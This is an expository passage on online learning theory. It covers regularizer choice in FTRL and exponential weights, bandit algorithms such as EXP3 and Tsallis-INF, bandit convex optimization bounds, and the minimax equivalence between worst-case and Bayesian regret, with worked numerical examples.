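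The learner could also run gradient descent on the probabilities, starting from the uniform distribution. With the same subtraction of $1/2$ from each loss, each gradient has length at most $\sqrt K/2$. The distance from this starting point to any single action is $\sqrt{1-1/K}$. The regret bound is therefore $\tfrac12\sqrt{(K-1)T}$, compared with $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$ for exponential weights, and the difference comes from the choice of regularizer.

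| Actions | Gradient descent, 10,000 rounds | Exponential weights, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 150 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 263 |

With two or three actions, gradient descent has a slightly better bound than the entropy-regularized method, but with a million actions its bound exceeds the number of rounds. This is because the Euclidean length of a gradient adds up contributions from all the actions, while the dual norm for entropy depends only on the largest contribution. Entropy has a larger range, but it grows only as $\ln K$.

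### The Gibbs variational formula and Bayesian updating

With a general prior $\pi$ in place of the uniform one, the natural penalty is the KL divergence from the prior. The minimum then has a closed form, which goes by the names of Gibbs and of Donsker and Varadhan:

$$\min_q\Big\{\sum_a q(a)L(a)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta}\Big\}=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_a\pi(a)\,e^{-\eta L(a)}.$$

The minimum runs over all probability distributions $q$, and the exponential-weights distribution attains it:

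$$q^*(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,e^{-\eta L(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi(b)\,e^{-\eta L(b)}.$$

To prove the formula, we take the logarithm of $q^*$, which is $\ln\pi(a)-\eta L(a)-\ln Z$, and insert it into the definition of $\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*)$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*)=\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)+\eta\sum_a q(a)L(a)+\ln Z.$$

Rearranged, this becomes

$$\sum_a q(a)L(a)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta}=-\frac1\eta\ln Z+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*)}{\eta}.$$

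Only the last term depends on $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=q^*$.

For example, suppose two options have equal prior weights and total losses of 1 and 3, and $\eta=1$. Keeping the prior gives an expected loss of 2 and a divergence of 0, for a total of 2. Putting all the probability on the better option gives a loss of 1 and a divergence of $\ln2\approx0.69$, for a total of 1.69. The total is smallest when the better option has a probability of 0.88. The expected loss is then 1.24 and the divergence is 0.33, and their sum, 1.57, equals the right-hand side of the formula.

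Now let the options be probabilistic models and let $L(i)$ be the total log loss of model $i$ on the data. With $\eta=1$, $q^*$ is the Bayesian posterior, so the posterior solves a regularized minimization problem. Among all distributions over the models, it has the smallest sum of expected log loss and KL divergence from the prior. This remains true when every model is wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on where the data came from. The minimum value of the sum is the total log loss of the Bayesian mixture. Evaluating the sum at the distribution that puts all its probability on model $i$ gives an upper bound on this minimum, which is the earlier guarantee for the mixture's log loss.

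In a power posterior, $\eta$ is below 1, so the penalty has more weight. At $\eta=0.4$, a unit of divergence from the prior counts 2.5 times as much as a unit of log loss.

The formula also improves the regret bound when many options are good. With the KL divergence from $\pi$ as the regularizer, the duality proof gives, for every distribution $q$ over actions,

$$\text{regret against } q\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

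Suppose that 1,000 out of a million actions are about equally good, and let $q$ be uniform over those. Its divergence from the uniform prior is $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$, half of the $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$ it would be if $q$ put all its weight on a single action. For 10,000 rounds and the best $\eta$, the bound falls from 263 to 186, because the learner only has to find the good group and not the best action within it.

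Gradient descent has a Bayesian reading too. Orabona runs exponential weights over all points of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with a Gaussian prior that has mean $x_1$ and variance 1 in every direction. After $t$ rounds of linear losses, the density at $x$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\|x-x_1\|_2^2-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle g_s,x\rangle\Big).$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian with variance 1. Its mean is $x_1-\eta\sum_s g_s$, the point that unconstrained gradient descent reaches. Geoffrey Gordon, who by Orabona's account was the first to propose FTRL, called it "Maximum a Posteriori", after the Bayesian practice of choosing the point with the highest posterior density.

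The Gaussian's variance never shrinks in this case because linear losses have no curvature, so a gradient of a given size moves the mean equally far in every round. If the losses curve upwards by at least a fixed amount $\beta$, and the learner includes this curvature in its update, the variance shrinks roughly as $1/t$ and the steps shrink with it. The regret is then at most $\tfrac12\sum_t\|g_t\|_2^2/(\beta t)$, which grows only as $\ln T$. In the guessing game, $\beta$ is 2 and the slopes are at most 2, so the bound is $1+\ln T$, or about 10 for 10,000 rounds.

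Zimmert and Lattimore found another link for bandits, using a prior over whole sequences of losses. For mirror descent with estimated losses, the regret bound is again the range of $R$ divided by $\eta$, plus $\eta/2$ times a sum that measures how far each estimate moves the learner. The same bound holds for the Bayesian regret when the learner replaces the mirror step by picking each action with the posterior probability that it is the best.

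In the proof, the mirror step minimizes the estimated loss plus $B_R/\eta$, so the next posterior cannot give a smaller value of this sum. This limits how much the learner loses by not taking the mirror step, and the limit depends on the divergence between successive posteriors. On average, these divergences add up to no more than the range of $R$, because a Bayesian's expected next posterior equals its current one. The Bayesian learner never uses $R$ or $\eta$, so the bound holds for every choice of them at once.

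## What does the choice of regularizer change in bandit problems?

Under bandit feedback, the learner can run FTRL on importance-weighted estimates of the losses, and each regularizer $R$ then gives a different bandit algorithm. In round $t$ the learner draws its action from

$$p_t=\arg\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,\hat L_{t-1}(a)+\frac{R(p)}{\eta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat L_{t-1}(a)$ is the estimated total loss of action $a$ so far. Negative entropy gives $p_t(a)\propto e^{-\eta\hat L_{t-1}(a)}$, which is EXP3. Lattimore and György (2020), in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, describe a more general recipe, in which the learner may draw its action from a different distribution than the FTRL point in order to explore.

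Entropy is a good regularizer under full information. Under bandit feedback, the regularizer also has to limit the effect of noisy loss estimates, and some other regularizers do this better.

### Curvature and noise

The general FTRL bound, with its fixed norm, is no use here. For entropy it charges the learner for the square of the largest estimate, which averages up to $\sum_a 1/p_t(a)$ and has no upper limit. A sharper analysis measures each estimate by the curvature of $R$ at the learner's current point. If $R(p)=\sum_a r(p(a))$ and losses are nonnegative, then for the regularizers below

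$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\text{range of }R}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\frac{\hat\ell_t(a)^2}{r''(p_t(a))}\Big].$$

A noisy estimate moves the learner less where $r''$ is large. The squared estimate for action $a$ has expectation $\ell_t(a)^2/p_t(a)$, so the inner sum has expectation $\sum_a \ell_t(a)^2/\big(p_t(a)\,r''(p_t(a))\big)$. A good regularizer therefore has a large $r''$ near $p=0$, where the estimates are noisiest, but not so large that the regularizer's range becomes large.

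| Regularizer | Curvature $r''(p)$ | Noise term per round | Range | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, $\sum p\ln p$ | $1/p$ | at most $\eta K/2$ | $\ln K$ | $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ |
| Tsallis entropy, $-2\sum\sqrt p$ | $1/(2p^{3/2})$ | at most $\eta\sqrt K$ | at most $2\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{8KT}$ |
| Log barrier, $-\sum\ln p$ | $1/p^2$ | at most $\eta/2$ | about $K\ln T$ | about $\sqrt{2KT\ln T}$ |

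(The log barrier is infinite at a single action, so its range here is for a comparator that gives every action a probability of at least $1/T$.)

With Tsallis entropy, both the noise term and the range grow as $\sqrt K$. The bound depends on their product, which is of order $K$ with no logarithm. The noise term also shrinks as the learner's probabilities concentrate on one action. For example, with ten actions that all have loss 1, the noise term is $3.2\eta$ when the probabilities are uniform and $1.3\eta$ when one action has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. For EXP3 it is $5\eta$ in both cases.

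Although the Tsallis entropy bound in the table has no logarithm, it is better than EXP3's only when there are more than about 55 actions. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is 894, compared with 679 for EXP3. Sharper methods give better bounds. For example, Lattimore and György give an efficient algorithm with regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$, which is 447 in this case.

*Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) was the first paper to remove the logarithm. Its method, later named the implicitly normalized forecaster (INF), shifts the estimated totals by a constant and then applies a function $\psi$, with the constant chosen so that the results sum to 1. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) gave a single analysis for a general $\psi$. An exponential $\psi$ gives EXP3, while suitable power functions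 give the optimal rate. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derived the optimal rate from Tsallis entropy, which includes the entropy in EXP3 as a limiting case.

For the Tsallis regularizer in the table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p_t(a)=\frac{1}{\eta^2\,\big(\hat L_{t-1}(a)-x\big)^2},$$

where the learner finds the constant $x$ numerically in each round. Probabilities therefore fall with the inverse square of the estimated loss instead of exponentially. With two actions, $\eta=0.1$ and a difference of 100 between the estimated totals, the worse action has a probability of about 1 in 121. Under exponential weights with the same $\eta$, it would be about 1 in 22,000.

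### Logarithmic regret without knowing that the losses are random

The same inverse-square rule turns out to suit random losses. Suppose each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, and let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between the mean loss of action $a$ and that of the best action. Good stochastic algorithms have pseudo-regret of order $\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta_a$, which requires picking a bad action in round $t$ with a probability of about $1/(\Delta_a^2t)$. Exploring more costs too much, and exploring less risks settling on the wrong action. After $t$ rounds the estimated totals differ by $\Delta_at$ on average, so with $\eta=1/\sqrt t$ the Tsallis rule gives roughly

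$$p_t(a)\approx\frac{1}{(\eta\,\Delta_a t)^2}=\frac{1}{\Delta_a^2\,t}.$$

With the regularizer used in *Tsallis-INF*, the learner explores at the right rate without knowing the gaps. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) show that other members of the Tsallis family would need a separate adjustment for each action, based on its unknown gap.

This calculation isn't a proof, because at these rates the noise in the estimated difference is as large as the difference itself. Zimmert and Seldin avoid the problem with a self-bounding argument, which compares two expressions for the pseudo-regret. Let $q_t(a)$ be the average probability of action $a$ in round $t$, and let $a^*$ be the best action. Up to lower-order terms, their refined FTRL analysis gives

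$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_T\;\le\;\sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sqrt{\frac{q_t(a)}{t}}.$$

The best action drops out of the sum because it contributes almost no noise once the learner picks it nearly always. For stochastic losses there is also the identity

$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_T=\sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Delta_a\,q_t(a).$$

Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the identity gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_T\;\le\;\sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Big(2\sqrt{\frac{q_t(a)}{t}}-\Delta_a\,q_t(a)\Big)\;\le\;\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sum_t\frac{1}{\Delta_a t}.$$

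The last step replaces each $q_t(a)$ with $1/(\Delta_a^2t)$, the value that makes its term largest. The sum of $1/t$ over the rounds is about $\ln T$, so the regret is at most about $\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta_a$. If the losses are adversarial, the identity fails, but the square roots of $K$ probabilities still add up to at most $\sqrt K$ in each round, and summing $\sqrt{K/t}$ gives at most $2\sqrt{KT}$. The same algorithm is used in both cases, and it doesn't take $T$ as an input.

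The version with these constants uses a less noisy estimate. Unless an action's probability is very small, the learner subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, and adds 1/2 to the estimates of all such actions. With all lower-order terms included, ten actions and gaps of 0.1, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Any losses | Stochastic losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 21,628 | 6,279 |
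| 100 million | 65,104 | 7,131 |

The proof assumes a single best action because it can drop only one action from the sum. Ito removed this assumption in 2021, according to *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026). *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) covers several best actions for other regularizers too, including ordinary entropy and the log barrier.

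### The experiments

Zimmert and Seldin compared Tsallis-INF with EXP3 and with two standard algorithms for stochastic bandits. UCB1 picks the action with the best optimistic estimate, and Thompson sampling picks each action with the posterior probability that it is best. They also included EXP3++ and Broad, two earlier algorithms meant for both stochastic and adversarial losses. They ran each game for 10 million rounds and repeated it 100 times.

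In the stochastic games, the best action had a mean loss of $(1-\Delta)/2$ and the others $(1+\Delta)/2$, for several values of $\Delta$ and $K$. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates had slightly higher regret, but much lower regret than all the other algorithms. UCB1, EXP3 and EXP3++ had about the same regret as each other, higher than both versions of Tsallis-INF, and Broad was far too slow to be practical.

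In a second set of games, the gap stayed fixed but all the losses shifted together. The mean losses of the best action and the others alternated between $(0,\Delta)$ and $(1-\Delta,1)$, with each phase 1.6 times as long as the last. The same action was best throughout, yet UCB1 and Thompson sampling suffered almost linear regret. Both rely on each action's average past loss, which here depends on when the learner tried it. When losses rise, the average of the action in use rises too, while an action the learner rarely tries keeps its low average from the earlier phase. The shifts barely affected the other algorithms, and Tsallis-INF had the lowest regret.

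In a third experiment, with 1,000 repetitions, one action had a mean loss of 9/16 and all the others had 7/16. Adding more equally good actions did not increase the regret of Tsallis-INF, which fits the later proofs.

### The price of preparing for the worst

Preparing for an adversary adds surprisingly little pseudo-regret when the losses turn out to be random. The leading term of the stochastic bound is at most twice the best possible when the gaps are small and the game is long. In shorter games the lower-order terms can dominate. In the example with 10 million rounds, a term of $28K\ln T$ accounts for 4,513 of the bound's total of 6,279.

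The guarantee also weakens gradually as the losses move from stochastic to adversarial. If an adversary corrupts stochastic losses by a total of $C$, the regret grows only by a term of order $\sqrt{C\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta_a}$. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) derives the stochastic and adversarial bounds from one optimization problem, and its bound still improves on the adversarial one when $C$ is almost linear in $T$. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) extends the regularizer and the argument to reinforcement learning.

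Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with optimal stochastic pseudo-regret can also have optimal expected regret against adaptive adversaries, or an optimal high-probability bound. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) show that, without further adaptation, the regret of FTRL bandit algorithms typically has variance of order $T^2$, so single runs can go as badly as with EXP3.

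Losses can also be easy without being random, for example when the best action's total loss $L^*$ is small. Zhang's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$ on any losses and keeps the logarithmic guarantee for stochastic ones. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $L^*=100$, $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is about 32, compared with about 316 for $\sqrt{KT}$. Plain Tsallis-INF cannot guarantee the small-loss bound because its noise term can be far larger than the learner's loss. If an action with probability 0.0001 loses 1 and the others lose 0, the learner's expected loss is 0.0001, but the noise term is $0.01\eta$. Zhang's learner therefore stops drawing actions whose FTRL probability is very small and uses the biased estimates of EXP3-IX.

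### Linear losses on a continuous set

In an adversarial linear bandit, the learner picks a point $a_t$ from a set in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and sees only the loss $\langle a_t,g_t\rangle$, where the adversary chooses the vector $g_t$. Treating the points as separate actions is impractical, because a grid with ten values in each of ten dimensions already has ten billion points. But since the loss is linear, only the $d$ coordinates of $g_t$ are unknown, so each observation is informative about every point.

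The learner can estimate the whole vector from one number. Let $M_t=\mathbb{E}_t[a_ta_t^\top]$ be the matrix of second moments of its random choice, and set

$$\hat g_t=M_t^{-1}a_t\,\langle a_t,g_t\rangle.$$

This averages to $M_t^{-1}M_tg_t=g_t$. If the learner runs exponential weights on $N$ points, the noise is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_b p_t(b)\,\langle b,\hat g_t\rangle^2\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_t\big[a_t^\top M_t^{-1}a_t\big]=\operatorname{trace}(M_t^{-1}M_t)=d.$$

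The dimension $d$ replaces the number of actions $K$ in EXP3's proof, and with some added exploration the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln N}$. A grid fine enough for $T$ rounds has roughly $N = T^d$ points, so $\ln N$ is about $d\ln T$ and the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, credits Dani and colleagues with a lower bound of the same order. For ten dimensions and 10,000 rounds, $d\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

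The estimate is unbiased only because the loss is linear in the action. If losses at different points were unrelated, an adversary could set the loss to 0 at one point and 1 everywhere else, and no learner could find that point among infinitely many. For smaller departures from linearity, *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (2026) proves that regret of order $C$ is unavoidable if the losses may deviate from linear ones by a total of $C$.

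### A gradient from a single loss

Many problems have convex losses that are not linear. In one of Lattimore's examples, a retailer proposes a price to each customer and loses money if the price is too high or too low. With full information, a learner can use subgradients to reduce such losses to linear ones, but a bandit learner sees only the loss at the point it played, not the slope.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan found a way around this in 2005, and Robert Kleinberg did similar work at about the same time. Instead of playing its current point $x_t$, the learner plays $x_t+\delta u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\delta$ is a small distance. It then uses the estimate

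$$\hat g_t=\frac{d}{\delta}\,\ell_t(x_t+\delta u)\,u.$$

In one dimension $u$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the estimate averages to

$$\frac{\ell_t(x_t+\delta)-\ell_t(x_t-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

which is the slope between two points, although the learner visits only one of them. In $d$ dimensions the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at $x$ is the mean of $\ell_t$ over a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$.

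The learner now runs gradient descent on these estimates. Suppose it plays in the unit ball and the losses, still between 0 and 1, never change faster than the distance between points. The estimates have length at most $d/\delta$, so gradient descent contributes at most $d\sqrt T/\delta$ to the regret. Playing away from $x_t$, smoothing the loss and staying a distance $\delta$ inside the ball each cost at most $\delta$ per round. The total is

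$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\delta}+3\delta T,$$

and the best $\delta$ makes this $2\sqrt{3d}\;T^{3/4}$. In ten dimensions the bound exceeds the number of rounds at $T=10{,}000$, and even after 100 million rounds it is still about 0.11 per round.

If the learner could evaluate the same loss function at two points, it could estimate the gradient from the difference, which Lattimore notes makes the problem much easier. With one evaluation, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is still possible if the losses are smooth and strongly convex. The gradient estimates become noisier near the boundary of the feasible set, and Hazan and Levy controlled this noise in 2014 with a regularizer that grows steeply there.

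### How fast can regret grow for convex losses?

It took a decade to show that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible for all bounded convex losses. The first proofs used priors on the losses and gave no algorithm. In 2017, Bubeck, Lee and Eldan found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $d^{10.5}\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, this bound improves on that of the 2005 method in ten dimensions only after $10^{40}$ rounds. As of the 2024 draft of Lattimore's monograph, the best upper bound was of order $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$, and the best lower bound was still the $d\sqrt T$ from linear losses.

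Both bounds improved in 2026. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) proves the best current upper bound, of order $d^{1.5}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. It holds with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary. The learner draws each point from a Gaussian distribution and uses the one observed loss to estimate the gradient and curvature of a smoothed loss. It then updates the Gaussian's mean and covariance, much as exponential weights would on quadratic losses. In effect, the learner adjusts its regularizer as it estimates the losses' curvature.

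These quadratic approximations are reliable only near the current mean, so the learner keeps the mean inside a region where it can trust them. An adversary might later move the best point outside that region, so the learner restarts whenever a test shows that it has done much better than every point inside. The proof shows that the learner's regret against all points is then negative, so restarts never add to the total regret.

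*The Price of Hidden Curvature* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) proves the best lower bound on regret, which is of order $d^{4/3}\sqrt T$ for $T\ge d^{10/3}$. The bound shows that convex losses are harder than linear ones under bandit feedback. This is surprising because with gradient feedback, a learner's regret on convex losses is never more than on their linear approximations. The losses in the proof have a bowl-shaped part that reveals the best point, but a larger term hides it everywhere except inside a narrow tube. The learner doesn't know where the tube is, so it needs many rounds to find it before it can use the curvature.

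For $T$ between $d^2$ and $d^{10/3}$, their lower bound is of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. This matches the rate of the 2005 method, so its simple one-point estimate is optimal in this range. In 100 dimensions, the range runs from 10,000 to about 4.6 million rounds, up to constants.

In long games the upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of $d^{1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is only about 1.5 when $d = 10$ and 10 when $d = 10^6$. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the lower bound under Rajaraman and Han's guidance, and the proof of the upper bound grew out of discussions with GPT-6 Astra.

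The new upper bound is of little use for games of realistic length, because it contains a factor of 100 times a logarithm, all raised to the fifth power. In ten dimensions and a million rounds, that factor alone is about $10^{17}$.

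## Is worst-case regret the same as Bayesian regret under the hardest prior?

A worst-case regret bound also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior. The minimax theorem for regret gives a converse under mild conditions. For some priors, even the best learner who knows the prior has Bayesian regret equal to the minimax regret, or arbitrarily close to it. The two problems therefore have the same value but can have different solutions, since a learner that is optimal under the hardest prior can still do very badly on particular sequences.

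### The theorem

Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, proved the theorem for full information. Let $P$ be a prior on the whole sequence of losses. Then

$$\inf_{\text{learner}}\;\sup_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\;=\;\sup_{P}\;\inf_{\text{learner}}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{Reg}_T].$$

On the left, the learner commits to a rule and the adversary then picks the worst sequence for it. On the right, the adversary announces a prior and the learner then picks the best rule for that prior. Statisticians call a prior "least favorable" if it attains the maximum on the right. As with expected regret, regret here is measured against the action that turns out best on the sequence drawn.

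The theorem assumes that the learner chooses from a convex, compact set (in $\mathbb{R}^d$, compact means closed and bounded). The losses must be bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's choice, and the adversary's options must also form a compact set. The game with $K$ actions and losses in $[0,1]$ meets these conditions if the learner chooses a distribution over the actions.

With full information, the learner sees the same losses whatever it plays, so it has no reason to explore. The best reply to a known prior is to minimize the expected loss of the current round, and the right-hand side becomes

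$$\sup_P\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\min_x\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t(x)\mid\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{t-1}\big]-\min_x\sum_t\ell_t(x)\Big].$$

*Bandit Convex Optimization* proves the same equality under bandit feedback. The best reply is harder to compute in this setting because the learner must also consider what each action would reveal.

### Why the order of play makes no difference

In a single-round game, one of two actions loses 1 and the other loses 0. Without randomization, the regret is 1 if the learner moves first and 0 if the adversary does. Now suppose both can randomize. If the learner moves first and picks action 1 with probability $p$, the adversary makes the likelier action lose, so the expected regret is $\max(p,1-p)$. If the adversary moves first and makes action 1 lose with probability $q$, the learner picks the action less likely to lose, so the expected regret is $\min(q,1-q)$. Whoever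 moves first does best by choosing a probability of 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/2 in both orders.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this example. The order of play doesn't matter if both players choose from convex sets, at least one of the sets is compact, and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's. Randomizing satisfies the convexity and concavity conditions because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. If the losses are convex in the learner's point, the learner doesn't need to randomize, but the adversary still does because regret is not concave in the losses.

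For a game of $T$ rounds, Abernethy and colleagues apply the theorem once per round, starting from the last:

1. They let the adversary choose a distribution over losses in the last round instead of a single loss. This changes nothing, because the adversary can put all the probability on the worst loss.
2. They swap the order of play in that round, so that the learner responds to a known distribution.
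3. They treat the resulting value as part of the payoff in the round before, and repeat.

This works because the learner's earlier choices affect only the losses it has already suffered. The adversary ends up with a distribution for each round that depends on all the earlier losses, and these distributions together form a prior on whole sequences of losses.

Under bandit feedback, what the learner knows depends on its own past actions, so the proof in *Bandit Convex Optimization* applies Sion's minimax theorem to the whole game at once. The learner randomizes over complete plans that each fix an action for every possible record of observed losses. Kuhn's theorem shows that a learner with perfect memory can do equally well by randomizing its action in each round.

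The two can also differ when the action set is not compact. Suppose the actions are the positive integers, and in each round the adversary names an integer $m$, so that every action below $m$ loses 1 and the rest lose 0. For any rule the learner uses, the adversary can name integers so large that, with probability close to 1, the learner's action is too small in every round. A large enough integer would lose nothing in any round, so the minimax regret is $T$. But if the learner knows the adversary's prior, it can choose an integer that is almost certainly large enough, so its Bayesian regret is close to zero under every prior.

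### Two actions and a fair coin

For two actions, we can work out the hardest prior and the best learner exactly. Under this prior, a fair coin decides in each round which action loses 1 and which loses 0, so every learner has an expected total loss of $T/2$.

Let $S_T$ be the total loss of action 1 minus that of action 2. It is a simple random walk, moving up or down by 1 in each round. The two totals add up to $T$, so the better action loses $(T-|S_T|)/2$, and every learner has the same expected regret:

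$$\frac{T}{2}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{T-|S_T|}{2}\Big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}|S_T|}{2}.$$

This is 0.5 for one round. For three rounds, $|S_3|$ is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, which gives 0.75. For large $T$ it is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or 39.9 for 10,000 rounds. If each action had an independent coin, the last figure would be only 28, because the actions would often lose together and their totals would differ less.

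No prior is harder than the single coin, because some learner guarantees a regret of $\mathbb{E}|S_T|/2$ on every sequence. Thomas Cover found such a learner in 1965, and *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) gives a general version of the method. With two actions, the learner in round $t$ takes the actual losses from earlier rounds and uses fair coin tosses to fill in the losses of later rounds. It leaves out round $t$ and plays the action with the lower total, breaking ties with another coin toss.

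In a game of three rounds, the learner starts with a probability of 1/2 for each action. Suppose action 1 loses in the first round. In the second round, the learner imagines one coin toss for round 3. If action 2 loses in that toss, the totals are tied, and otherwise action 2 is ahead, so the learner plays action 1 with probability 1/4. These are the four sequences in which action 1 loses first:

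| Losing action in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Learner's probability of picking it | Learner's expected loss | Best action's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The other four sequences are mirror images. The regret is 0.75 in every sequence because the learner chooses its probability so that both possible outcomes of the current round are equally bad for it. *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding* (2011) derives a rule of this kind by solving for the last round first and working backward. An adversary cannot increase the regret by using other losses in $[0,1]$, so $\mathbb{E}|S_T|/2$ is the exact minimax regret for two actions with full information. Hedge's bound of 59 for 10,000 rounds is about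 one and a half times the exact value.

Cover's result applies to much more than this benchmark. Suppose we set a target error rate for each binary sequence of length $T$, and changing one bit of a sequence never changes its target by more than $1/T$. Then some learner achieves exactly these error rates if and only if they average 1/2 over all $2^T$ sequences. The average must be 1/2 because every learner is wrong half the time on average when the bits are fair coin tosses. An error rate below 1/2 on some sequences therefore requires one above 1/2 on others, much as giving one action more prior weight in Hedge leaves less for the rest. Rakhlin and Sridharan recommend accepting high error rates on sequences that are unlikely to occur.

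*On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998) shows that fair coins are also the hardest prior when a learner predicts bits and competes with any set of forecasters that fix their predictions in advance. The paper gives an exact formula for the minimax regret in this case, and an algorithm by Chung attains it by averaging over all possible continuations of the sequence. The paper has no such formula for forecasters that react to past bits.

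### What makes a prior hard

A prior under which the world keeps changing can be easy for the learner. In an example from Abernethy and colleagues, the learner guesses a number in $[0,1]$ in each of $T$ rounds and loses its distance from the true number, which in round $t$ is uniform between $(t-1)/T$ and $t/T$. A learner who knows this guesses the midpoint each time and loses 1/4 in total on average. The best fixed guess is about 1/2 and loses about $T/4$, so after 10,000 rounds the learner's regret is about $-2{,}500$. A hard prior must be unpredictable, and some fixed action must also do well in hindsight.

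The simplest candidates draw every round independently from one distribution $p$. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the smallest expected loss that any fixed choice has under $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the distribution of the outcomes that actually occur. A learner who knows $p$ then has Bayesian regret

$$T\,\big(\Phi(p)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\hat p)]\big).$$

Suppose that under $p$, action 1 loses with probability $q$ and action 2 loses otherwise. Then $\Phi(p)=\min(q,1-q)$, which has a kink at $q=1/2$. When $q=1/2$, the observed frequency of action 1's losses typically differs from 1/2 by order $1/\sqrt T$, and a deviation in either direction lowers $\Phi$ by the size of the deviation. Multiplying by $T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. Abernethy and colleagues prove that any kink in $\Phi$ produces regret of at least this order. A kink occurs where two different choices are both optimal under the same distribution.

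If the learner instead names a number in $[-1,1]$ and its loss is the squared error, $\Phi(p)$ is the variance of $p$, which has no kink. The expected loss is $T$ times the variance for a learner who knows the distribution and $T-1$ times the variance for the best constant in hindsight. The expected regret is therefore the variance, which is at most 1 for any $T$.

But the minimax regret in this game grows as $\ln T$, so independent draws are not the hardest prior. A harder one produces only the numbers 1 and $-1$. In round $t$, 1 has probability $\tfrac12(1+c_tS_{t-1})$, where $S_{t-1}$ is the sum of the earlier numbers and the constants satisfy $c_T=1/T$ and $c_{t-1}=c_t+c_t^2$. Each outcome slightly raises the chance that it will occur again. The Bayesian regret is the sum of the $c_t$, about $\ln T-\ln\ln T$, or roughly 7 for 10,000 rounds. This prior depends on $T$ from the first round,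 because the recursion starts at the end of the game.

Dependence between rounds also matters for linear losses on the unit ball in two or more dimensions. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones, with either sign equally likely. Every learner then has an expected loss of zero. By Pythagoras, the gradients add up to a vector of length $\sqrt T$, so the best fixed point has a total loss of $-\sqrt T$. The expected regret is therefore $\sqrt T$, or 100 after 10,000 rounds. Repeating one gradient with independent random signs gives only about 80. Lazy gradient descent is FTRL with half the squared Euclidean norm as regularizer, and the FTRL regret bound is exactly $\sqrt T$ here, so lazy gradient descent is optimal, including the constant.

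Independent draws are enough if we only want to know which power of $T$ the minimax regret grows with. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) shows this for all the games it considers, which have finitely many actions and a wide range of feedback, and include bandits. In each game, an adversary that draws independently from one fixed distribution can force the regret to grow with the same power of $T$ as the minimax regret, up to logarithmic factors. The distribution may depend on $T$, as it does in the lower bound for bandits with $K$ actions.

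### Proving that an algorithm exists

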